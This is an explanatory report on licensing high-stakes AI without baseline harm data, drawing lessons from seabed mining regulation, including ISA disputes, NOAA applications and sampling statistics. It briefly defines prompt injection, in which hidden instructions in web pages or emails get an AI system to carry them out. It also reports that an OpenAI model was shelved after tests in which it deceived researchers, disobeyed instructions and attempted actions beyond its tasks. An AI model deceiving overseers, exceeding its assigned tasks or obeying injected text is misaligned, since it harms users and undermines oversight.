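# Licensing high-stakes AI when there is no baseline for measuring harm: lessons from deep-sea mining

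## Permits, baselines and who decides today

Licensing means that nobody may begin an activity until a public authority permits it. Governments license medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and mines, and US lawmakers are now considering whether to license the most capable AI systems as well. To tell whether a licensed activity does harm, an authority has to compare the world with the activity to the world without it. For many AI systems, nobody recorded the conditions before the system was introduced, so the authority has no baseline for that comparison. Regulators of deep-sea mining have the same problem. They include the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and NOAA, the US ocean agency that handles mining applications under a 1980 US law. Their disputes offer worked examples for AI licensing, provided the two cases are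 alike in the relevant respects.

Suppose a hospital group applies to use an AI system to sort emergency patients by urgency. The regulator worries that the system will rate a gravely ill patient as able to wait. Triage nurses sometimes make that mistake too, but the hospitals have never counted how often. The regulator approves the system, and in the first year 30 patients whom it rated as non-urgent die or need intensive care within a day. If the nurses used to miss 50 such patients a year, the system has probably prevented harm, but if they used to miss 10, the number has tripled. Because the regulator doesn't know the earlier number, it has no good reason either to renew its permission or to withdraw it.

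That permission is a permit, an official authorisation without which the activity is unlawful. Deployment means putting an AI system into real use, as distinct from training or testing it. The hospitals lack a baseline, a measured description of how things stand, and how much they vary, before an activity begins. The variation matters as much as the average. If the nurses missed 12 patients one year, 31 the next and 19 the year after, then 30 missed in a year under the AI system is weak evidence that the system does worse. The same 30 would be alarming if the nurses' yearly figure had always stayed between 18 and 21.

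A regulator needs to know what would have happened without the activity. A baseline is the usual evidence for this counterfactual, but it is good evidence only while other conditions stay fairly stable. Suppose a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department in the month the AI system arrives, and the number of patients doubles. The nurses would have missed more people than before even without the system, so a regulator who simply compared the new count of missed patients with the old one would blame the software for the effect of the closure.

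### Three kinds of missing knowledge

People who complain that there is "no baseline" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes a baseline is missing because nobody has taken the measurement, although the method exists. In the triage case, senior doctors could re-rate a sample of patients for a few months before the system arrives and count the nurses' errors. Biologists likewise know how to collect sediment cores and count the animals in them, but no ship has taken cores from some stretches of the Pacific sea floor. This gap can be filled with time and money if the work is done before the activity starts.

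In other cases there is no agreed way to measure harm. Biologists can count the worms in a core, but they have no settled measure of how well a deep-sea ecosystem works as a whole, or of how much decline would amount to serious harm. Damage to public trust is a similar problem for AI. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI law's focus on measurable risk suits tangible harms such as privacy violations and discriminatory outcomes, but misses what generative AI does to public debate and to trust in the institutions that help people tell reliable information from unreliable. Pollsters ask about trust, but there is no agreement that any particular poll result captures the harm, and more polling would not produce that agreement.

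Regulators can't design a baseline study for a harm that nobody has thought of. In 1977 scientists exploring a rift near the Galápagos Islands found dense communities of animals around hot springs on the sea floor, living on bacteria that get their energy from chemicals instead of sunlight. Companies had been planning to mine the deep seabed since the 1960s, and nobody listing the possible damage before that dive could have included the loss of those communities. Prompt injection is a similar case for language models. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI system reading the text will carry them out. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, more than two years after OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers. An assessor in 2020 would have had little reason to plan for it. For harms like these, the regulator is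 left with cruder protections, such as keeping broad records that may turn out to be useful and preferring deployments that can be reversed.

### What makes a deployment consequential

Measuring a baseline takes money and time, and for most software it would not be worth the effort. The case for requiring one is stronger when the possible harm is more severe, would affect more people, or would be harder to undo.

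Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) define "intolerable" risks broadly in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. The category includes severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, and unwelcome changes to a society's values, and the causes they consider range from weapons development to discrimination. They recommend comparing a model with "appropriate base cases" to judge whether it adds minimal or substantial risk. This is sound advice, but it requires someone to have a base case. They also concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range.

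Severity and exposure often don't rise together. Lenders use AI to judge creditworthiness, and the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that EU law treats this use as high-risk. A wrongly refused loan does less damage than a missed heart attack, and the bank can reverse it, but one scoring system may judge millions of people. Raman and colleagues expect the most likely insidious harm to come from the cumulative effect of AI systems working in critical fields, and a missing baseline matters most for this kind of harm. Everyone would notice a biological attack even without a baseline, though they might still argue about whether AI had helped the attackers. But no single event would alert anyone to a rise in wrongful loan refusals from 4 to 6 per cent.

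Late evidence of harm is more useful when a system can be withdrawn. The hospital group can switch off its triage system, so a regulator who learns after a year that it does harm can still protect later patients. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies. Even if monitoring then established the harm beyond doubt, the regulator might have no way to stop it.

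### Who grants permission now

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest scheme for checking AI systems before use, but for most of the systems it covers, no authority issues a permit. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, carries out a conformity assessment, checking the system against legal requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The provider then documents the result and declares that the system complies. Outside assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that already need outside certification.

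These duties do not yet apply. The law firm Orrick reports in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026) that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments now in force, moved the starting date for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those uses are in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin is largely exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so the delay also increases the number of systems that nobody will have had to assess.

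The delay arose because European lawmakers had written the duties before anyone had agreed on how to check compliance. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed for their assessments were not ready, and companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Danish Standards, also links the postponement to the need for standards.

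In the United States, a company that wants to sell an AI system as a medical device, such as one that flags possible strokes on brain scans, usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first. Most such companies qualify by showing that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk take a separate route, and the riskiest devices need full approval, normally with clinical evidence. The most common route largely avoids the baseline question, because the company compares its device with an existing one and no one has to establish how patients fared without either.

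Driverless cars need permits in some US states. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. In October 2023, it suspended permits held by the operator Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Driverless cars probably have the best baseline of any AI deployment, because police and insurers have counted human drivers' crashes for decades, though they miss many minor ones.

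General-purpose models, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, mostly fall outside such schemes. The EU imposes duties on their developers but does not require advance approval. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus in legislation on the most advanced ("frontier") models that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. Developers usually still decide for themselves whether to release a model.

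OpenAI, for example, decided for itself whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had been preparing to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks. The decision was cautious, but OpenAI ran the tests, set the safety standard and judged the result, and no statute gave a public authority the final decision.

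The US government has nonetheless gained considerable informal control. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, White House adviser Kevin Hassett suggested in the spring of 2026 that AI models be approved much as the FDA approves medicines, and met resistance from industry and colleagues. President Trump's executive order of 2 June then disclaimed any mandatory licensing or permitting of new models. Ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure more narrowly, as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's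 request, and released it widely only after the administration had reportedly approved it.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. In the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied giving approvals. The sequence of events supports the critics, at least for the two companies involved. Outsiders cannot judge the standard the government applies, including whether it compares a new model with any baseline, because officials finalised a voluntary testing framework in August and had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

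### Three bills in Congress

A binding federal permit scheme would need a basis in statute, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out when the June order appeared. Three proposals from late 2026, not counting a separate bill to ban superintelligence, would provide that basis to different degrees, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find the same basic structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced AI, and a government power to block dangerous models.

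Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would do the testing.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. An earlier version from July would have required developers to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks no later than its deployment, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by her office (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

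The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three bills with a formal Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues rate it the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

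The difference between MONITOR and SAFE matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. An approval requirement keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, while a blocking power allows the release of a model that has passed its required tests unless the regulator blocks it. Inconclusive evidence will be common where no baseline exists. The choice between the two designs then largely determines the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when the evidence does not decide the matter.

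All three proposals centre on evaluating the model. An evaluation can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack or deceive its users, but not how many such attacks or deceptions were happening before its release. Someone has to collect that information separately. The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes this harder. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Developers would keep releasing models in the meantime, and after each release it is too late to measure the conditions that preceded it.

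## How the deep-sea mining dispute came to turn on missing baselines

Unlike the three AI bills, which start with tests of the model, international seabed law starts with the baseline. Since 2000, the ISA has required companies exploring for minerals to collect baseline data, years before anyone may mine. Governments still disagree about whether those companies have collected enough data and who should decide.

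### Nodules and the common heritage

Polymetallic nodules are lumps of metal-rich rock, often about the size of a potato, that lie on the deep sea floor or half-buried in its mud. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, which manufacturers use in batteries and steel. The crew of the British research ship HMS *Challenger* found the first ones in 1873. Miners are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico. It lies under four to five and a half kilometres of water and covers about 4.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than the European Union.

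To mine the nodules, a company would drive a tracked machine across the sea floor, suck them up along with the top layer of sediment, and pump them through a pipe to a ship. Nobody has yet done this commercially. Animals live on the nodules, which grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so mining would remove habitat that no regulator could restore.

The zone lies beyond the jurisdiction of any country. A ship may generally keep the fish it catches on the high seas, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, signed in 1982, made the seabed minerals there the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim them, and any mining must benefit humanity as a whole, with the economic proceeds shared fairly. The Convention created the ISA, based in Kingston, Jamaica, to organise and control the mining, and requires it to protect the marine environment effectively from mining's harmful effects.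 More than 170 states have joined the Convention, but the United States has not.

All members sit in the ISA's Assembly, which gives final approval to mining rules after a 36-member Council negotiates and adopts them. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 members, elected by the Council, reviews companies' plans and assesses environmental impacts. The Commission's role is advisory, but its recommendation to approve a mining plan is hard to reject. Under a 1994 agreement that modified the seabed part of the Convention, the Council must accept that recommendation unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's interest groups. The Council could therefore have to approve a plan even if many of its members doubted the baseline.

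### Exploration comes with a duty to measure

A company that wants to mine in the international area must find a member state to sponsor it and sign an exploration contract with the ISA. The contract runs for 15 years, can be extended, and gives the company the sole right to survey a stretch of seabed. In return, the ISA's regulations require the company to gather environmental baseline data and monitor its own effects against them. In practice, this means repeated voyages to sample sediment, water, currents and animals, so that scientists can later distinguish the effects of mining from ordinary changes between seasons and years.

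This design is attractive because the company that hopes to profit pays for the measurements and has to take them while the seabed is still undisturbed. But it makes the supply of data depend on the company's commercial prospects. At the ISA's session of July 2026, the Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, reported that many contractors had spent much less than they had projected and were slowing their exploration, which they blamed on the lack of mining rules. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a detailed record of the meeting, also reports that Eriksen praised some contractors' science as excellent but asked many of them to explain better how their studies would produce baseline data. The Deep-Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of scientists, warned that contractors' uneven sampling could leave considerable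 gaps.

There is something of a deadlock because some governments want more data before they will let mining begin, while some contractors want to see the mining rules before they pay for more data. Requiring a baseline, even early on, doesn't guarantee that it will be good.

### Nauru starts the clock

The 1994 agreement guards against endless negotiation with a provision usually called the two-year rule. If a member state says a company it sponsors intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to complete the mining regulations. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" an application on the basis of the Convention and any rules it has provisionally adopted.

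In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked the rule, which gave the Council a deadline of 9 July 2023. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company.

Lawyers disagree about what would happen after a missed deadline. Some think the Council would have to approve the application, at least provisionally, while others think a duty to "consider" it leaves room to refuse. On the first reading, a company with poor baseline data could gain permission simply because diplomats had been slow. Legislators who set a deadline for an AI regulator likewise have to say whether an application is approved or refused if the deadline passes without a decision.

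Critics questioned NORI's own data almost at once. In July 2021 NORI published an environmental impact assessment for a trial of its collecting machine in part of its contract area, and critics objected that it lacked baseline data from the site itself. Studies from elsewhere in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone could not fill that gap. An assessor needed to know which animals lived in the machine's path and how much their numbers varied, and samples from hundreds of kilometres away are poor evidence of either.

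The objection concerned a short trial, not commercial mining, and it is not evidence that the trial did serious damage. NORI supplied more information, and the trial was cleared to proceed when the Commission's review ended in September 2022. The machine collected about 4,500 tonnes of nodules that autumn. After that, anyone studying the undisturbed state of that ground had to rely on whatever samples NORI's scientists had already taken.

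The Council missed the 2023 deadline for finishing the regulations. It had declared that March that nobody should mine commercially without them, and in July it set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. NORI told the ISA that it would submit its application to mine on 27 June 2025 anyway, but its parent company turned to another regulator before that date.

### The American route

In late March 2025, delegates at the Council's session in Kingston learned that The Metals Company's US subsidiary intended to apply for permission under American law. Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's Secretary-General, responded that any unilateral action would violate international law. The US government disagrees, arguing that the Convention's seabed rules bind only the states that accepted them and that other states keep an older freedom to use the high seas.

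American permission would come under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress intended as an interim measure until an international treaty took over. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* explains that the act provides for exploration licences, which cover surveys, research and test mining, and commercial recovery permits, which cover mining for sale. Lockheed Martin holds two exploration licences that date from 1984, but no company holds a recovery permit.

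President Trump revived this largely dormant law with an executive order on 24 April 2025, which promoted seabed mining as a way to reduce American dependence on rival countries for minerals. The Metals Company applied for a recovery permit later that month. On 21 January 2026, NOAA began allowing companies that already have exploration data to apply for the licence and the permit together. The Metals Company filed a combined application the next day. It covers about 65,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Latvia, up from 25,000 in the company's first permit application, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*.

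The change affects when NOAA judges the baseline. Previously, a company would explore under an American licence and return later with its results to ask for a permit. The combined procedure removes that interval, which is reasonable if the exploration is complete. Gerard Barron, The Metals Company's chief executive, says the company's 15 years of work provide "sufficient information" to begin commercial operations. By November 2026 the company counted 46 peer-reviewed studies based on its data. That is a substantial body of research, but a regulator cannot judge from the number of studies whether they cover the right places, animals and years.

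Much of the relevant information came from exploration under ISA contracts. At the July session, Greenpeace pointed out that data gathered by NORI and its sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited, had informed the application to NOAA, and questioned whether NORI had acted in good faith. The ISA had required a baseline so that it could judge a future mining application, but the company was able to take the results to a different authority. The ISA still has access to some of the results. *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reports that in April 2026 the company submitted samples-based data from 2013 to 2022 to the ISA's open database, DeepData.

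The ISA has found it hard to respond. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors asking about any circumstances that might put them in breach of their obligations, including the duty to accept the ISA's control of seabed mining. All reported none, and two called the request unlawful. NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining then asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, to suspend the inquiry.

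On 18 July the Chamber issued interim orders. It told the ISA to clarify for the two companies the procedure that had led to the inquiry, and told both sides to cooperate and avoid aggravating the dispute. The wider case continues. Two days after the orders, the Council considered and approved an extension of NORI's exploration contract, which the Commission had recommended. Several states insisted that approving the extension was not a judgment on whether NORI had complied with its obligations.

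### What counts as enough science

The mining rules were still in draft when the July 2026 session ended. Delegates had made progress on test mining and regional environmental plans, but had not settled issues including environmental limits, inspection and the rights of coastal states. In March 2025 they had agreed that the rules should aim to prevent "harmful effects" on the marine environment, not only "serious harm". This makes the baseline problem harder, because effects can be harmful without being serious, and detecting a smaller change against natural variation takes more samples over a longer period.

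By the end of the session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, which would halt permits until a set date or until certain conditions are met. They included Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo, which announced their support during the meeting. The 46 make up more than a quarter of the ISA's members but well short of a majority, and the ISA has not adopted a halt. Nauru (listed in the *Bulletin* as Naoero) replied that a moratorium has no basis in the Convention. It also complained that, five years after it invoked the two-year rule, the Council still had no clear deadline for finishing the regulations.

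The most useful exchange for the baseline question came from an agenda item in which Vanuatu asked members to identify the most important gaps in scientific knowledge and to consider a transparent process for judging whether the evidence was adequate. Summing up the informal talks, Vanuatu distinguished the "best available science" from "sufficient scientific evidence".

The two phrases set very different tests. Suppose a research ship has sampled one corner of a mining area twice, and nobody else has been there. Those samples are the best available science about the area, but they may be far too few to show whether a later drop of a third in the number of worms came from mining or from a year with little food. A regulator required to use the best available science can comply however little is known, because some evidence is always the best there is. If the evidence must also be sufficient,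 it can fall short, and the regulator then has to wait, get more data or refuse permission to mine.

Vanuatu did not propose how many samples or years would be enough. Members reached no consensus and agreed to return to the subject at their next annual session, in July 2027. Opus Oceani, an observer organisation, objected that science never offers certainty. That is true, but a sufficiency test need not require certainty. Twenty years of hospital records can be enough to compare a new triage system with triage by nurses, even if the result is uncertain. The objection has more force against a regulator who refuses to say in advance what would suffice, because an applicant could then never satisfy the test.

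US officials had taken a different position two months earlier. At an industry conference in May 2026, Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, conceded that the agency did not know everything but said "we are not going to wait to try and figure everything out". Megan Carr, of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which then oversaw mining in US waters, argued that the remaining uncertainty was about operations and that "we understand the science". *NOAA says deep-sea mining “not going to wait” for environmental impact certainty* (Thomas, 2026) also quotes Carr as saying that nobody will know the environmental impact until the activity takes place.

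Carr's two positions are hard to reconcile at full strength. A more charitable reading is that scientists understand the kinds of damage mining could do, but only mining will show how large the damage is. Carr's remedy was to "pause, reassess, pivot", an approach known as adaptive management, in which mining starts under monitoring and officials change the conditions as results come in. Without a good baseline, though, officials may have no clear signal to pause. NOAA had itself noted the previous year that scientists needed to better understand the links between the seafloor, the mid-depths and the surface before anyone could assess how significant the effects would be.

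Despite their rhetoric, the officials and the 46 countries both accept that important facts are unknown. They disagree about whether a regulator should establish those facts before or after issuing the first permit.

### The application before NOAA

NOAA has not approved The Metals Company's plan to mine. On 28 April 2026 it found the combined application "fully compliant", and a week later Thomas's report incorrectly said that the application had been approved. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), the official notice published in August, says that the application complies with the law's information requirements, meaning that the company had supplied the required documents. The notice adds that statements in the application do not necessarily reflect the government's views. At the July session in Kingston, the US delegation said that such notices were not approvals.

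The next stage is certification, in which NOAA decides whether the applicant and its plan meet the act's requirements to proceed. The agency then publishes a draft environmental impact statement and draft conditions, takes public comments, completes the statement and makes its final decision. To issue a licence or permit under the act, NOAA must find that the activity cannot reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on the quality of the environment. It would have to decide what the baseline data can support when it makes that finding, not at the compliance stage.

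The picture is more confusing because the company has two live applications, for areas it calls USA-A and USA-B.

| | USA-A | USA-B |
|---|---|---|
| Permission sought | Exploration and commercial mining | Exploration only |
| Area | About 65,000 km² | About 122,000 km² |
| Certification | Decision expected by mid-December 2026 | Granted in May 2026 |
| Impact statement | Follows certification | In preparation since August 2026 |
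| Final decision | Pending | Pending |

The Metals Company announced the USA-B certification in *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application* (2026). The decision now due concerns USA-A. A Reuters report of 9 November, carried by Marine Technology News as *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), describes it as a decision on the licence and permit, wording that suggests mining could begin soon afterwards. But according to Hupp's summary of the company's conference call three days later, *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations* (2026), NOAA will decide on *certification*, which would only open the final environmental review and further public comment. Hupp's account is probably right, because it fits the order of steps in the law. In early December NOAA did not appear to have announced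 its decision.

On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying an exploration application, evidently the one for USA-B. In *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, says the agency withheld all the relevant materials from the public, including studies of the likely effects. If so, outside scientists could not check the evidence before NOAA moved the application forward.

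The same two groups were among the plaintiffs who won two rulings about US waters, where a different law governs mining. The government planned to auction mining leases off American Samoa and the Mariana Islands. The National Marine Fisheries Service, part of NOAA, had concluded that the leases were "not likely to adversely affect" any endangered or threatened species. The plaintiffs said it reached this conclusion in a short letter with no analysis. In November, Judge Jill Otake ruled in both cases that the government had violated the Endangered Species Act, as The Maritime Executive's *US Court Rules Deep-Sea Mining Approvals Violated Endangered Species Act* (2026) reports.

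The rulings show that an American court may refuse to accept an agency's unsupported assurance that harm is unlikely, at least where a statute requires the agency to examine the question first. They do not decide anything about The Metals Company's applications in international waters. The first ruling also did not stop the auction off American Samoa, which the government held three days later, offering 31 million acres of seabed, according to *How the courts could still sink Trump’s deep-sea mining plans* (Mulkey, 2026).

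## Testing whether a baseline is good enough: the seabed evidence

Whichever authority rules on The Metals Company's plans will have to judge whether the company's baseline can support a conclusion about harm. The ISA has given contractors more than 100 requirements for what to measure. But according to *Evaluating the quality of environmental baselines for deep seabed mining* (2022), it had published no criteria for judging whether a baseline was complete or good, so a poor one might still satisfy the rules. Two field studies from 2025 help because they show how much sampling it took to measure damage that nearly everyone expected.

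### What a baseline contains

According to the International Seabed Authority's policy brief *Building Robust Deep-Sea Environmental Baselines* (2025), a baseline combines physical, chemical, geological and biological measurements. Oceanographers record currents, temperature, noise and light, partly to predict where mud stirred up by mining would drift. Chemists analyse the water and sediment, and geologists map the sea floor. Biologists survey life from bacteria to whales and study how populations in different places are connected.

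Much of the biological evidence starts with a box core, a steel box that cuts a block of sediment, typically half a metre square, out of the sea floor. On the ship, scientists slice the block, wash the mud through a fine sieve and preserve the animals that remain. Specialists later identify the animals under microscopes, often with the help of DNA. The laboratory work is slow, so a regulator that orders a baseline a few months before mining starts won't have it in time.

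A single survey shows conditions on only one date. Deep-sea animals live on food that sinks from the surface, and the supply changes with the seasons and with El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that recurs every few years. If food is scarce in a year after mining starts, the effects can look like mining damage, while plentiful food can hide real damage. Miners also benefit from repeated surveys because, as the International Seabed Authority points out, people would otherwise blame mining for every change that happened while it was going on.

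By 2024 contractors had spent about US$414 million on environmental baseline studies and made 270 research cruises. The ISA's open database held more than 177,000 records of organisms. This large body of data is spread over an enormous area. Simon-Lledó and colleagues (2023), in *Carbonate compensation depth drives abyssal biogeography in the northeast Pacific*, pooled photographs from 12 expeditions to the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Their images covered just over 150,000 square metres at 28 locations, about 20 football pitches in a region they put at 6 million square kilometres (sources draw its boundaries differently). Most such studies cover less than 5,000 square metres.

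*New deep-sea Amphipoda from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone*, a 2026 paper that describes 24 new species of small crustaceans, cites a count of 5,578 animal species recorded in the zone, 88 to 92 per cent of them without a scientific name. Biologists can still count an unnamed species under a temporary code, but unless they define and publish the code carefully, another team may not know whether it has found the same species.

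Amon, Gollner and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of scientific gaps related to the effective environmental management*, reviewed 306 articles and interviewed 42 people to find out whether scientists knew enough for regulators to decide on mining. They concluded that few categories of publicly available knowledge were complete enough for such decisions, even in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the best-studied nodule region. Estimates suggested that a quarter to three-quarters of the species at sampled sites there had not yet been collected. Scientists also knew little about change over time, because they had gathered most of the data haphazardly.

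The ratings rest on expert judgement, and the team included people from both a mining contractor and a conservation coalition. The team could not see contractors' confidential data, so some sites may be better known than the review suggests. The review also predates both 2025 studies.

### Separating damage from natural change

Ecologists use a method called the before-after-control-impact design. They sample a site where mining will take place and a similar control site where it won't, both before and after the mining. Then they compare how much each site changed. Suppose they count animals per square metre and get these averages:

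| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined site | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Control site | 100 | 90 | −10 |

Someone who looked only at the mined site would say that mining had removed 40 animals per square metre. But density also fell by 10 at the control site, where nobody mined, so natural change probably explains 10 of the 40. The estimated effect of mining is a loss of 30:

effect = (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30

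The same method would help with the hospital whose neighbour closed its emergency department. A second hospital that had a similar increase in patients but kept nurses in charge of triage could serve as the control.

The subtraction assumes that both sites would have changed by the same amount without mining. No one can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the two sites changed similarly in earlier years, which requires at least two surveys before mining begins.

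A control site farther from the mine is safer from drifting mud but may have different animals. If mud from the mine had reached the control site and killed the 10 missing animals, the true effect would be a loss of 40 animals, and the subtraction would understate it by a quarter. Several control sites are better than one because an odd event at any one site then has less influence on the result.

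### How many samples are enough

Even on undisturbed ground, one core may hold twice as many animals as the next. If researchers take only a few cores, they can't tell a real decline from an unlucky draw. A common rule of thumb gives the number of samples, n, for each group in a simple comparison of two groups:

n = 16 × variance / effect²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual samples spread around their average. The effect is the smallest change the researchers want to detect. The number 16 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size.

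With a standard deviation of 50 animals per square metre, the variance is 2,500. To detect a drop of 50, researchers need 16 × 2,500 / 2,500, or 16 samples in each group. To detect a drop of 20, they need 16 × 2,500 / 400, or 100. The formula divides by the square of the drop, so halving the drop quadruples the number of samples needed.

The before-after-control-impact design needs about twice as many samples per cell (one site at one time) because its result depends on four averages instead of two, and each average adds sampling error. In this example, the researchers would need 32 samples per cell, or 128 in total, to detect a drop of 50. To detect a drop of 20, they would need 200 per cell, or 800 in total.

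An 80 per cent chance of detection means missing one real effect in five. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, researchers would replace the 16 in the formula with about 26. Ardron, Simon-Lledó and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Effects of Deep-Seabed Nodule Mining*, recommend the 95 per cent chance because missing an effect could leave harm unnoticed.

Ardron and colleagues drew thousands of random samples from photographs of the Clarion-Clipperton sea floor and deleted animals by computer to simulate damage around a mine. They focused mainly on a disturbance that removed about 24 per cent of the animals and 5 per cent of the species, because species losses grew much faster beyond that point. With samples of about 750 animals each, researchers could detect this disturbance from three sites by counting animals, but needed about 24 sites if they counted species. They recommend at least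 five samples of 500 to 750 animals each, plus controls.

Detecting smaller effects sometimes required more sampling than any realistic budget would cover. If researchers tracked only how evenly the animals were divided among species, they would have needed 77 sites to detect a disturbance that killed about 5 per cent of the animals. Two standard measures of diversity rose at first as the damage increased, because the simulated damage fell mainly on the most common species, so an official relying only on those measures might have concluded that mining benefited the sea floor.

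Whether a baseline is large enough depends on how small a change it must detect. Scientists can work out what it would cost to detect a 10 per cent or a 40 per cent loss, but deciding which loss is unacceptable is a legal and political question. If the regulator doesn't decide, a company can take a few samples, find no statistically significant change and report that mining had no effect. Amon and colleagues warn that such a result can give false assurance.

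### The 2022 collector trial

The best test of these methods so far is the trial of NORI's nodule collector. The trial's 2021 impact assessment had at first lacked data from the site. In October 2022 the machine drove over 80 kilometres of sea floor inside a field two kilometres by four. In *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity*, Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues (2025) studied the animals in the sediment, mostly worms, crustaceans and molluscs between 0.3 millimetres and 2 centimetres long.

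The team sampled the seabed on three expeditions in the two years before the trial and one about two months after it. They sorted 4,350 animals from 80 box cores and identified 788 species. After the trial, a remotely operated vehicle guided some of the cores into the machine's tracks. The team could use only two of their four comparison sites as controls in the statistics because they had not sampled the others often enough.

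In the tracks, the density of animals was 37 per cent lower than it had been the month before the trial. The number of species per core fell by 32 per cent, from an average of 32.5 to 22.2. The average densities, in animals per square metre, also show how much the sea floor changed by itself:

| Site | Nov 2020 | May 2021 | Sept 2022 | Dec 2022, after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test site | 332 | 249 | 168 | 106 (in the tracks) |
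| Western control | 222 | 271 | 170 | 225 |
| Eastern control | 313 | 274 | 215 | 234 |

Density at the test site halved before the machine arrived. A company or regulator with only the November 2020 survey as a baseline would have recorded a fall of 68 per cent and attributed all of it to the machine. Stewart and colleagues think the most likely cause of the earlier decline is a change in food supply linked to El Niño, but two years of data are too little to tell whether the decline was seasonal, random or part of a longer trend.

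The 37 per cent loss is measured only against the test site's own earlier density. Between September and December 2022, the test site lost 62 animals per square metre, while the two controls gained an average of 37 per square metre. A before-after-control-impact comparison adds the controls' gain to the test site's loss, giving a loss of 99 animals per square metre, or about 48 per cent of the density expected without the trial. By this measure, the 37 per cent figure understates the damage. But neither control's increase was statistically significant, so the extra loss may be due to chance in sampling.

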